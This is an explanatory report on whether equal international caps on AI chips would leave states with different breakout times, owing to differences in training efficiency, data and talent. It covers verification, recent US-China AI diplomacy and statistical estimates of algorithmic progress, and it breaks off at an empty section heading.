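# Algorithm, Data and Talent Advantages Under Equal AI Chip Caps

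## What an equal chip cap equalises and what it leaves out

An AI chip cap is a limit, set by an international agreement, on the AI chips a state may hold or run. Chips differ in speed, so a cap would count them in equivalents of one standard chip, commonly the H100, a data-centre processor that Nvidia introduced in 2022. No such cap is in force. It is one of several proposals under which rival states, above all the United States and China, would refrain from building AI systems they consider too dangerous. An equal cap would allow two states the same amount of hardware, but they might still differ in their ability to build a forbidden system, because building one takes more than hardware.

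### Compute, algorithms and data

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A developer trains the network by repeatedly running examples through it, measuring the errors and changing the parameters slightly. The arithmetic this takes is called training compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

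Algorithms and data decide how much a developer gets for that arithmetic. Algorithms include the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its parameters, and the later stages of training in which the model learns from feedback on its answers. As for data, a developer who filters out junk and adds worked solutions to hard problems will usually end up with a better model from the same number of operations. Compute efficiency covers both: it is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, whether through better algorithms or better data. Effective compute combines it with the hardware:

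effective compute = physical training compute × compute efficiency

Suppose developers in one state are three times as efficient as those in another, giving the first state an efficiency lead of 3. The second state would then need 3 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model that the first trained with 10^24 FLOP. An inspector who counted chips in both states would find no difference between them. The formula treats efficiency as one number that holds at every scale, which is a simplification because some gains grow or shrink with the amount of compute a developer uses.

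### Why agreements start with chips

Chips are physical objects, and frontier training needs thousands of them at once, in buildings whose power supplies are easy to spot. Few firms design advanced chips, and fewer can manufacture them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, base their case for verification on these facts. Inspectors could track new chips from the small number of factories that make them, and intelligence agencies could look for existing chips through supply-chain records, power consumption and whistleblowers. An algorithm, by contrast, fits in a file or a researcher's memory. A state cannot give up a method the way it can give up processors, because it still knows the method afterwards.

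Counting chips is still hard. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, since each government would assume the other was hiding some chips. They also reject tracking only new chips and waiting for the old ones to become a negligible share of the world's total, because they think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. An equal cap with verified counts on both sides would already be a considerable achievement.

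A chip cap also differs from a training threshold, which limits the total operations in one training run. The two are connected as follows:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × time

A chip cap limits how many chips a state can own, but the state could still train a large model by running them for longer. A compute threshold limits the total computation used in any single training run. Under a threshold alone, a state could own any number of chips, so it would be well placed to exceed the threshold quickly if it later decided to.

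### Breakout time and detection time

In arms control, that last possibility is called breakout. Breakout time is how long a state would need to build a forbidden system after deciding to break an agreement. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it usually means the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Detection time is how long the other parties would need to notice a violation.

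To judge whether an agreement protects it, a government has to compare its rival's breakout time with its own detection time. If the rival would need eighteen months and inspectors would notice within three, fifteen months remain for protests, sanctions or stronger measures. If the rival would need only two months, it would have the forbidden system before inspectors noticed, and the government that complied would have gained very little by signing.

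Scher and colleagues raise this worry as an objection to their own plan. The objection is that leaving AI chips in existence makes breakout too quick. If states instead decommissioned the chips and their supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their plan nevertheless keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be sufficient.

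Equal caps equalise one factor in breakout time. A state with an efficiency lead would still need fewer operations to reach the same system, so it would need less time, other things being equal. Its rival would therefore have a smaller margin of safety than the leading state has.

### What a chip count misses

Four kinds of advantage would escape an inspector who only counted chips:

- Training methods: developers who know better network designs and training recipes get more capability from every chip, and they can keep what they know secret.
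- Data: two states with identical hardware may train on text, code and records of very different quality. Some of the most useful material sits with private firms or government agencies.
- People: somebody has to invent the methods and make them work at scale, and researchers with that skill are few and unevenly spread between countries.
- AI systems that do research: a model that can do the work of an AI engineer runs on the same capped chips as any other program. The more efficient methods it finds can make up for hardware its owner does not have.

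### A draft agreement with limits on research

Scher and colleagues belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states and form the first Executive Council. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and inspections.

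The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring. Runs below 10^22 FLOP require neither. The upper limit is low by recent standards. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Both are open-weight models, which means anyone can download their trained parameters, so the draft would ban new training runs as large as those behind models the public already has. The drafters chose a conservative limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

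A further rule bars anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. An H100 running at half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. Sixteen of them would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only a week to reach 10^22. The rule therefore makes a hidden run of the prohibited size very slow, unless the violator links several hidden clusters, but does little to slow a hidden run just over the monitoring line.

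Even the two-year figure holds only if algorithmic efficiency stays constant. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability have fallen threefold each year. At that rate, the largest cluster a coalition could safely leave unmonitored would shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider certainly undesirable and perhaps impossible.

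For this reason the draft also has separate research restrictions, which forbid or supervise research likely to raise AI capability. Scher and colleagues reason that if an agreement limits only compute, better algorithms will keep raising capability. They fear both the steady threefold trend and a sudden jump. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that could come with hardly any warning. They also worry that approaches other than deep learning (the training of large neural networks) might need far less hardware from the start.

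The restrictions would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think the restrictions are enforceable, partly because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant work, and governments could follow them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

The scheme calls for the halt to begin before anyone has trained a system that can substantially automate AI research. After that point, an agreement would have to control inference (running finished models) as well as training, and inspections would become more invasive.

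The draft applies the same training limits to everyone and does not centre on a quota of chips per state, but it has the same problem as an equal cap. A ban on new research can stop an efficiency lead from growing, but it cannot remove the methods that a state's developers have already learned. Scher and colleagues list the surrender of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. This partly overstates the loss, since American researchers would still have their knowledge when the agreement took effect.

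### Where diplomacy stands

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. The two governments have since arranged something far more modest. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not imply that the talks concern superintelligence as Scher and colleagues use the word. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence, with the next round in November.

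The commitments were limited. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House did not define an incident, and that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The US trade representative said chip export controls were not on the agenda, according to Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Dialogue was meant to share methods for testing models and set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

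Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The most specific outcome, according to Bessent, was the leaders' agreement to keep humans involved in any major military action. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

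It is unclear whether the Dialogue had met by early December. Gilad Abiri's 24 November opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as scheduled for that month. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

American chip policy conflicts with an equal cap. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the reasoning from Bessent, who called the technological lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that holds this view wants more chips than its rival, and an equal cap would require it to give up that advantage. The two sides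 have announced no limit on how many chips either may hold or how large a model either may train, so an equal cap remains hypothetical.

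## How a lead in training efficiency shortens breakout time

A simple model shows how much an efficiency lead shortens breakout time:

breakout time = preparation time + C / (A × F)

C is the training compute the forbidden system would need at some reference level of efficiency. A is the state's compute efficiency relative to that reference, and F is the combined speed of its chips. Preparation time covers the work before the training run, such as taking chips off other jobs, assembling data and testing code. An equal cap equalises F but not A or preparation time.

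The model is only an illustration. Its second term is the training-compute formula solved for time. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses the same arithmetic to calculate how many chips inspectors would have to sample to catch a forbidden run. Shavit assumes that chips share the work perfectly and always run at full speed. For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, full speed is about 10^15 operations a second, but real training runs achieve less.

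### A worked example

Suppose an agreement allows each state 100,000 chips, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 40% of the H100's peak. The follower, the state with less efficient training, needs 10^27 FLOP to train the forbidden system, a thousand times the limit Scher and colleagues propose for a training run. The follower's chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or 289 days. Either state would need 60 days to prepare, and the other parties would notice a violation 120 days after the decision to break out.

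| Efficiency relative to the follower | Training time | Breakout time | Margin after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (the follower) | 289 days | 349 days | 229 days |
| 3× | 96 days | 156 days | 36 days |
| 10× | 29 days | 89 days | none |

If the follower breaks out, its rival has more than seven months to react between detection and the end of training. If a state with a 3× lead breaks out, the follower has five weeks. At a lead of about 4.8×, the follower has no time to react, because training takes 60 days, the same as the time between the end of preparation and detection. A state with a 10× lead finishes training a month before the breakout is detected.

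A positive margin may still be too short for a government to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an agreement between a leading and a following country. Gan requires the detection delay plus the response time to be shorter than the time the violator needs to catch up. By that test, the 36 days in the middle row help only a government that can decide on a response and carry it out within five weeks.

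Assuming a fixed detection time makes the result look more clear-cut than it would be. Gan treats detection as random, with findings arriving at an average monthly rate. If detection in the example took 120 days on average but could happen at any moment, the chance of catching a breakout before it succeeded would be about 95% for the follower, 73% for a state with a 3× lead and 52% for a state with a 10× lead. Inspectors would need to cut the average detection time to about 31 days to have a 95% chance of catching the state with a 10× lead. Identical inspections in both countries would therefore protect the leader from a breakout by the follower better than they would protect the follower from one by the leader.

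The chance of detection needed to deter a violation depends on what the states stand to gain. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of getting caught is enough, because a violator that fails loses the benefits of cooperation and ends up in a race. That figure is based on invented payoffs, and a breakout attempted anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that believes one forbidden system could be catastrophic would want a much higher chance of detection.

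The result also depends heavily on C, the compute the forbidden system needs. If C were only 10^26 FLOP, even the follower would finish in 89 days, before detection. If it were 10^28, even a state with a 10× lead would take 349 days. A 10× lead decides whether detection comes in time only if C is between about 2 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Below that range both states finish before detection, and above it inspectors have time to catch both. In general, the range of C over which a lead matters in this way spans the same factor as the lead. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, so C may or may not fall in that range.

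### From a lead in months to a factor

People usually describe a national lead in AI as a number of months, whereas the formula needs a ratio. If developers' compute efficiency rises by a steady factor each year, the conversion is:

efficiency lead = yearly gain ^ (lead in months / 12)

The yearly gain is itself uncertain. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year, and Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, published a best guess of about 10×. At these three rates, a seven-month lead in methods is worth the following:

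| Yearly gain | Value of a seven-month lead | Training time in the example | Margin after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.9× | 152 days | 92 days |
| 10× | 3.8× | 76 days | 16 days |
| 60× | 11× | 27 days | none |

Each month of lead gives a larger advantage when progress is faster, because the follower's methods are further out of date. A negotiator could therefore know the lead exactly in months and still not know whether the agreement was safe.

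The conversion applies only to a lead in methods. When one country's best model matches another's seven months later, part of the delay may come from having fewer chips, and an equal cap would remove that part. If chips explained half of the seven months, the lead in methods would be worth about 2× at the tenfold yearly rate, instead of 3.8×. The conversion also assumes that the follower now uses the methods the leader used seven months ago, which may not be true. An Epoch AI author calls it "clearly false" that all laboratories have equally good software at any one time, although the same author assumed this in an earlier estimate.

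### Preparation time and the size of the cap

If both states need the same preparation time, their breakout times differ by a smaller factor than their training times. In the example, a 10× lead makes training ten times faster but breakout only 3.9 times faster. A 3× lead makes breakout 2.2 times faster.

The follower loses this protection if the leader can prepare without arousing suspicion, perhaps under cover of permitted work. If detection still takes 120 days, but counted from the start of training, a state with a 3× lead would finish in 96 days, before being detected, and its rival would lose the 36-day margin. Experienced engineers might also prepare faster, so the leader would gain on both terms of the formula.

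Lowering the cap to 50,000 chips per state lengthens every state's breakout time, to 639 days for the follower, 253 for a state with a 3× lead and 118 for a state with a 10× lead. The follower's margin against the 3× state grows from 36 days to 133. The gap between the breakout times of the follower and the 10× state doubles, from 260 days to 521. The lower cap should therefore suit a government that mainly wants time to react, but not one that wants equal breakout times.

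Negotiators could instead start from the breakout time they want and work back to a cap. The LessWrong post *AI breakout time*, written shortly before the September 2026 summit in Washington, proposes this approach, modeled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. Under the proposal, the stronger the AI models that states may keep, the fewer chips they may have. For instance, allowing OpenAI's GPT-6 with a given number of chips might give the same breakout time as allowing Anthropic's Fable 5.0 with twice as many. The post recommends aiming for at least two to three years, so that the true breakout time is still at least one year if the estimate is too optimistic.

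In the worked example, a cap of about 95,000 chips would keep the follower's breakout time at one year, but the cap would have to be about 9,500 for a state with a 10× lead in training efficiency. If both states must have the same cap, it has to be low enough for the more efficient state, so the follower gives up chips because its rival trains more efficiently.

### Why efficiency is more than one number

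A may vary with scale, so a lead measured on small models could be wrong for the forbidden system. Suppose a state has a 3× lead at 10^24 FLOP and the lead grows by 50% with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^27 FLOP, the lead would be about 10×, which would eliminate the 36-day margin in the worked example. Other leads could shrink with scale, so estimates of the threat based on small experiments would be too high.

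A state may also know methods that it does not use. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, examines Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would pause advances in AI software while their stocks of chips kept growing. Companies could still research algorithms but would have to publish them, and a consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Forethought warns that a violator could then adopt all the banned methods almost at once. A in the formula should therefore be the efficiency a state could reach after breaking the agreement, which might be much higher than that of its permitted models.

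Forethought is also worried about chips, because Plan A would let total compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033. It estimates that a burst of AI-driven progress that would have taken a year could then take two weeks, and detection within several days might come too late. A cap that held the number of chips steady would prevent this speedup, but it would not stop unused methods from accumulating.

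Better training methods help less when the forbidden system requires more than training. Suppose half of the follower's 289 days went on real-world tests that take everyone equally long. A 10× lead would then cut the total to 159 days rather than 29, and the margin after detection would be 99 days. Running a finished model can also take a lot of compute. Barnett discusses inference scaling, in which developers get better answers by letting a model work longer on each problem. If a dangerous capability depended on this, a state would need chips to run the system as well as to train it. Barnett notes that such heavy use might be possible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

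### Efficiency also affects detection

The example uses the same detection time for both states. In practice, a more efficient state would probably be harder to detect, because it would have less activity to hide.

This is clearest at declared data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The owner keeps a record of what its chips have done, inspectors check the record, and the owner then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The number of chip-hours such a run needs depends on the owner's training efficiency. To complete the example's run within a year, the follower would have to hide 79% of its chips' work. A state with a 3× lead would have to hide 26%, and a state with a 10× lead only 8%. Inspectors might therefore need far more precise records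 to confidently rule out a forbidden run by the leader than by the follower.

A lead in training efficiency can also make a secret data centre harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. To finish the run in a year, the follower would need a hidden site with about 79,000 chips, well above that size. A state with a 10× lead would need about 7,900, which satellites might not spot. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer records. The paper concludes that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to become intractable as violations need less compute.

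Assuming an equal detection time therefore probably makes the agreement look more effective than it is. If inspectors needed 180 days to catch a state with a 3× lead, that state would finish 24 days before they caught it.

### When the follower must do research first

The formula describes a single training run by a state that already knows what to do. A follower may have to discover some of the methods first. Gan's model includes this. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it learns from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time to catch up is:

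catch-up time = ln(1 + d × G / a) / d

G is the capability gap when the leader stops, d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the capability the follower adds each month through its own research.

Gan's full simulation also lets research speed up over time. A follower six months behind, which initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. It takes twice its original lag because it soon has little left to copy. If the follower instead has the leader's research capacity and no diffusion, it catches up in 4.4 months. This is less than its original lag because it now has more compute than the leader had when making the same progress. Deterring a secret advance takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring in the second case as in the first.

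These figures describe an invented scenario, but they show why a leader might resist equal caps. If equal caps give the follower more chips than it would otherwise have had, the follower can catch up sooner. The leader would still build a forbidden system faster than the follower, but it would have less time to respond if the follower cheated.

### What an agreement would have to measure

Inspectors could estimate F from a verified chip count and the share of peak speed that training runs achieve. The other quantities are harder to estimate.

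Negotiators would first have to define what the agreement forbids, because C depends on it. A system slightly better than today's best may need little more compute, while one that could replace human researchers may need a great deal. Negotiators would then need to estimate the ratio between the two states' values of A. Data on past models can suggest how quickly efficiency rises and how much it differs between developers, and training experiments can test whether those differences grow with scale. The observed lag between countries' models helps only if analysts can separate the effect of methods from that of chips, and it may not reflect methods that a state is holding back.

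Preparation time depends on people, data and AI research assistants, so it may differ between the states. Detection time also needs a separate estimate for each state that accounts for that state's efficiency.

The estimates would have to be fairly precise. In the worked example, a 3× lead leaves five weeks to act and a 5× lead leaves none, so a government that could only place the lead between 2× and 10× would not know whether it had time.

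## Statistical estimates of efficiency gains and of differences between developers

Researchers have used records of past models to estimate how much compute efficiency improves each year and how much developers differ. For each model they need a release date, an estimate of training compute and a measure of capability, usually scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

Researchers have to infer a model's efficiency because no record lists it. They usually estimate how much of an improvement came from extra compute and credit the rest to better methods, an approach that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens to the way economists measure productivity. An error in the compute estimate therefore also distorts the estimate of the developer's efficiency.

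### Lines through the cheapest models

In the simpler method, a researcher chooses a capability level and finds the first model that reached it, then every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models on a graph of compute against time gives the rate at which the compute needed for that capability is falling.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) applied this method to models from March 2023 to September 2025. (Scher is also first author on the draft agreement with limits on research.) It measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Scher fitted lines at twelve score levels, and the median result was a 16-fold fall in compute each year. An average weighted toward the levels with better data was 57×, which the title rounds to 60×.

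The slowest line implies an efficiency gain of 2× a year and the fastest 30,000×. Each line is based on only two to eight models, so one unusual model can change the slope greatly. The 30,000× line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with far less compute. Scher accepts that methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Anthropic's methods were presumably already better, in which case the line counts a difference between two developers as progress over time.

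A commenter on the post argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, two models whose developers supposedly used a lot of compute to make up for weak methods. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, so the commenter withdrew the claim but kept other objections. Developers of newer models may have prepared them better for the benchmarks. Reasoning models also need less training for a given score because they use more compute to work through each problem before answering.

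Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed a Qwen model released 7.5 months earlier while using about a tenth of the training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of roughly 40× a year. But it also writes much longer answers, which makes it more expensive to run. Allowing for such problems, Scher estimates an overall gain of 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×.

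### Regressions on compute and date

A regression uses all the models at once. The researcher writes an equation that relates capability to compute and date, then finds the values that fit the data best. The best-known example is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. Their equation was:

loss = E + A × e^(−a × t) / N^α + B × e^(−b × t) / D^β

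Loss is the model's error in predicting text, N is its parameter count, D is the number of training tokens and t is the time in years. E is the error that would remain however large the model became. The exponents α and β describe how much adding parameters and data reduces the error, while a and b describe how much more effective the same model size and amount of data become each year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. Epoch AI now gives a much wider interval, 1.5× to 64×, based on updated data. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model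 learns to predict text, and excludes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems.

Comparing models across several years is difficult because most benchmarks soon become too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. In the paper's equation, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and its score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI uses the same method to combine many benchmarks into a single capability scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

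They then estimated efficiency with two further equations:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

yearly gain = e^(yearly rise in b / k)

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta varied only the amount of compute within each generation. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an efficiency gain of about 6× a year.

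Only twelve models determine k, and the estimated yearly gain is 5× from the first Llama models, 4× from Llama 2 and 20× from Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the range is 1× to 50×. When Ho, Denain and colleagues instead estimate k from every model with known compute, the yearly gain drops to between 2.7× and 3.5×. They think this is too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the estimate attributes some of the gain from better methods to compute.

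| Estimate | Data | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7× | 1.8×–6.3×, or 1.5×–64× with updated data |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 179 models on one scale, 12 of them used to find k | 6× | 1×–50× |
| Scher, fitted lines | Models from 2023–2025 at twelve score levels | 16× (median), 57× (weighted average) | 2×–30,000× across levels |
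| Scher, overall judgement | Fitted lines and earlier estimates | 20× | 2×–200× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Earlier estimates, with an allowance for post-training | 10× | 2×–50× |

The last row is the judgement of Anson Ho, who worked on both regressions. Ho puts an 80% chance on the range from 2× to 50× and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". A seven-month lead in methods is worth 1.5× at the bottom of that range and 9.8× at the top. In the worked example, a 1.5× lead leaves the follower 133 days between detection and the end of training, and a 9.8× lead leaves none.

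Other researchers favour lower figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year. In October 2026, Tadepalli combined four estimates into a weighted average of about 2.5×, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Half the weight is on the falling cost of running models rather than training them, so the average is only partly comparable with the figures in the table.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

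The researchers disagree partly because they are measuring different things. Scher estimates catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods would bring to the best models if compute stayed constant. It is harder to measure because it depends on hypothetical models, such as one trained with 2012 methods and today's compute.

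Catch-up may well be faster, because a developer that comes second knows the goal is achievable and may have heard how the first developer did it. It can also use distillation, training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capability of the larger BERT with 3% of the training compute. Researchers normally count only the small model's compute, so distillation looks like a large gain in efficiency even though someone had to train the large model first.

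An agreement must account for both the rate of catch-up and the rate of frontier progress. Catch-up determines how soon a fixed training threshold becomes too high. Barnett points out that the threshold must fall once developers can build a dangerous model below it. The efficiency lead in a breakout depends more on frontier progress if the forbidden system is stronger than any existing model. In that case there is no teacher model to distill from, and Epoch AI notes that distillation does not help a developer exceed the best capability it could already reach with the same compute. A state that had kept up mainly by distillation could therefore be much less efficient at building the forbidden system than its recent models suggest.

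### The assumption that all developers are equally efficient

The 2024 regression models efficiency as depending only on the date, so it cannot detect a lead by one company or country. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this assumption can also distort the estimate of the yearly gain.

The problem arises because companies decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the companies with the best methods also train on the most data, the regression attributes some of the benefit of the methods to the data, and the estimated yearly gain is too low. But a company with excellent methods might need less data to beat its competitors. If that pattern dominates, the estimate is too high. Whitfill does not know which pattern is more common.

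In a simulation with a true gain of 45% a year, Whitfill got an estimate of 16.5% when the correlation between method quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much the simulated companies differ, so Whitfill advises against taking them too seriously.

One comparison suggests that the 2024 figure is too high. Experiments that held methods fixed put β, the exponent on data, at about 0.37, while the 2024 regression put it at about 0.04. Because the yearly gain in data efficiency is b divided by β, a β nine times too small makes the gain nine times too large. Applied to the whole estimate, the correction would reduce 2.7× a year to about 1.1×. Whitfill offers this correction only as a first pass, since the two studies differ in many other ways, and the 2024 paper attributes the low β to the scale of the models in its data. Ho calls the criticism "potentially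 quite a devastating rebuttal" but still believes in gains of several times a year, partly because studies using different approaches all find fast rates.

### Measuring developers separately

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, drop the assumption and estimate an efficiency for each major developer. Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They calculate training compute with the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token and measure capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Their equation is:

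ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which rises more steadily with compute than the score does. The period effect represents progress that all developers share. The developer effect is a company's average advantage after allowing for compute and date, and the model effect is whatever remains.

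To express an effect as a compute factor, Mertens and colleagues ask how much extra compute would have raised the score by the same amount:

compute factor = 10^(effect / 0.79)

Across all 809 models, differences in compute explain 32% of the variation in performance, shared progress explains a few per cent, and 47% is specific to individual models. Developer effects, which reflect lasting differences in efficiency between companies, explain 14%, and up to 34% in some smaller samples limited to major developers.

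Mertens and colleagues report efficiency factors of 2.3× for DeepSeek and 60.5× for Microsoft, both relative to a group of small developers. Microsoft is therefore not necessarily 60 times as efficient as its main competitors. The other factors below follow from the published coefficients.

| Developer | Country | Compute factor relative to small developers | Statistically distinguishable from small developers |
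|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | 61× | Yes |
| Microsoft | United States | 60.5× | Yes |
| 01.AI | China | 23× | Yes |
| xAI | United States | 13× | No |
| OpenAI | United States | 10× | No |
| Anthropic | United States | 9× | No |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | China | 7× | Yes |
| Google | United States | 6× | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 5× | Weakly |
| DeepSeek | China | 2.3× | No |

The table shows no clear national ranking. The two highest factors belong to American developers, but 01.AI, a Chinese start-up, ranks above OpenAI, and Qwen ranks above Google. The estimates for three leading American laboratories are very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for OpenAI runs from 0.2× to about 550×, so the data are compatible with OpenAI being less efficient than the small developers or hundreds of times more efficient.

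Some of the largest differences depend on the size of the model. Microsoft is about 27 times as efficient as DeepSeek in the full sample, but only 1.3 times as efficient in a separate regression on the larger half of the major developers' models. Microsoft's skill at building small models may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly it could build a large forbidden one. OpenAI's estimated advantage over DeepSeek varies less, from 4.6× in the full sample to 4.2× among larger models. In the worked example, a lead of that size would leave the follower between three and nine days after detection. But OpenAI does not publish its training compute, so this estimate depends heavily on guesses.

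Models from the same company also differ in efficiency. After allowing for compute, date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, the ratio is 186. Mertens and colleagues suggest that experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning cause this variation, and errors in the data probably contribute. A company's average may therefore be a poor guide to what a state could achieve in a breakout, when it would use the best recipe it had.

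### How much compute explains at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues also find that compute accounts for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. They compare Llama 2 70B, the top model of their first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model of their last, which was trained with nearly 5,000 times as much compute. Compute made up 77% of the summed contributions to Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of those to GPT-4.5's.

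Developers made larger efficiency gains below the frontier. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, with company-specific methods contributing about as much as shared progress. Shared progress gave a 7.5× efficiency gain overall, but all of it came between the first and second periods and none between the second and third, so converting it to a yearly rate would be risky.

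Mertens and colleagues conclude that no country is likely to stay dominant in AI without better access to compute. Efficiency would still matter under equal caps, because the 88% figure describes a period in which the compute behind the best model grew enormously. If two states train for the same time on the same number of chips, any difference between their models comes from methods, data and luck.

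### Weaknesses in the data

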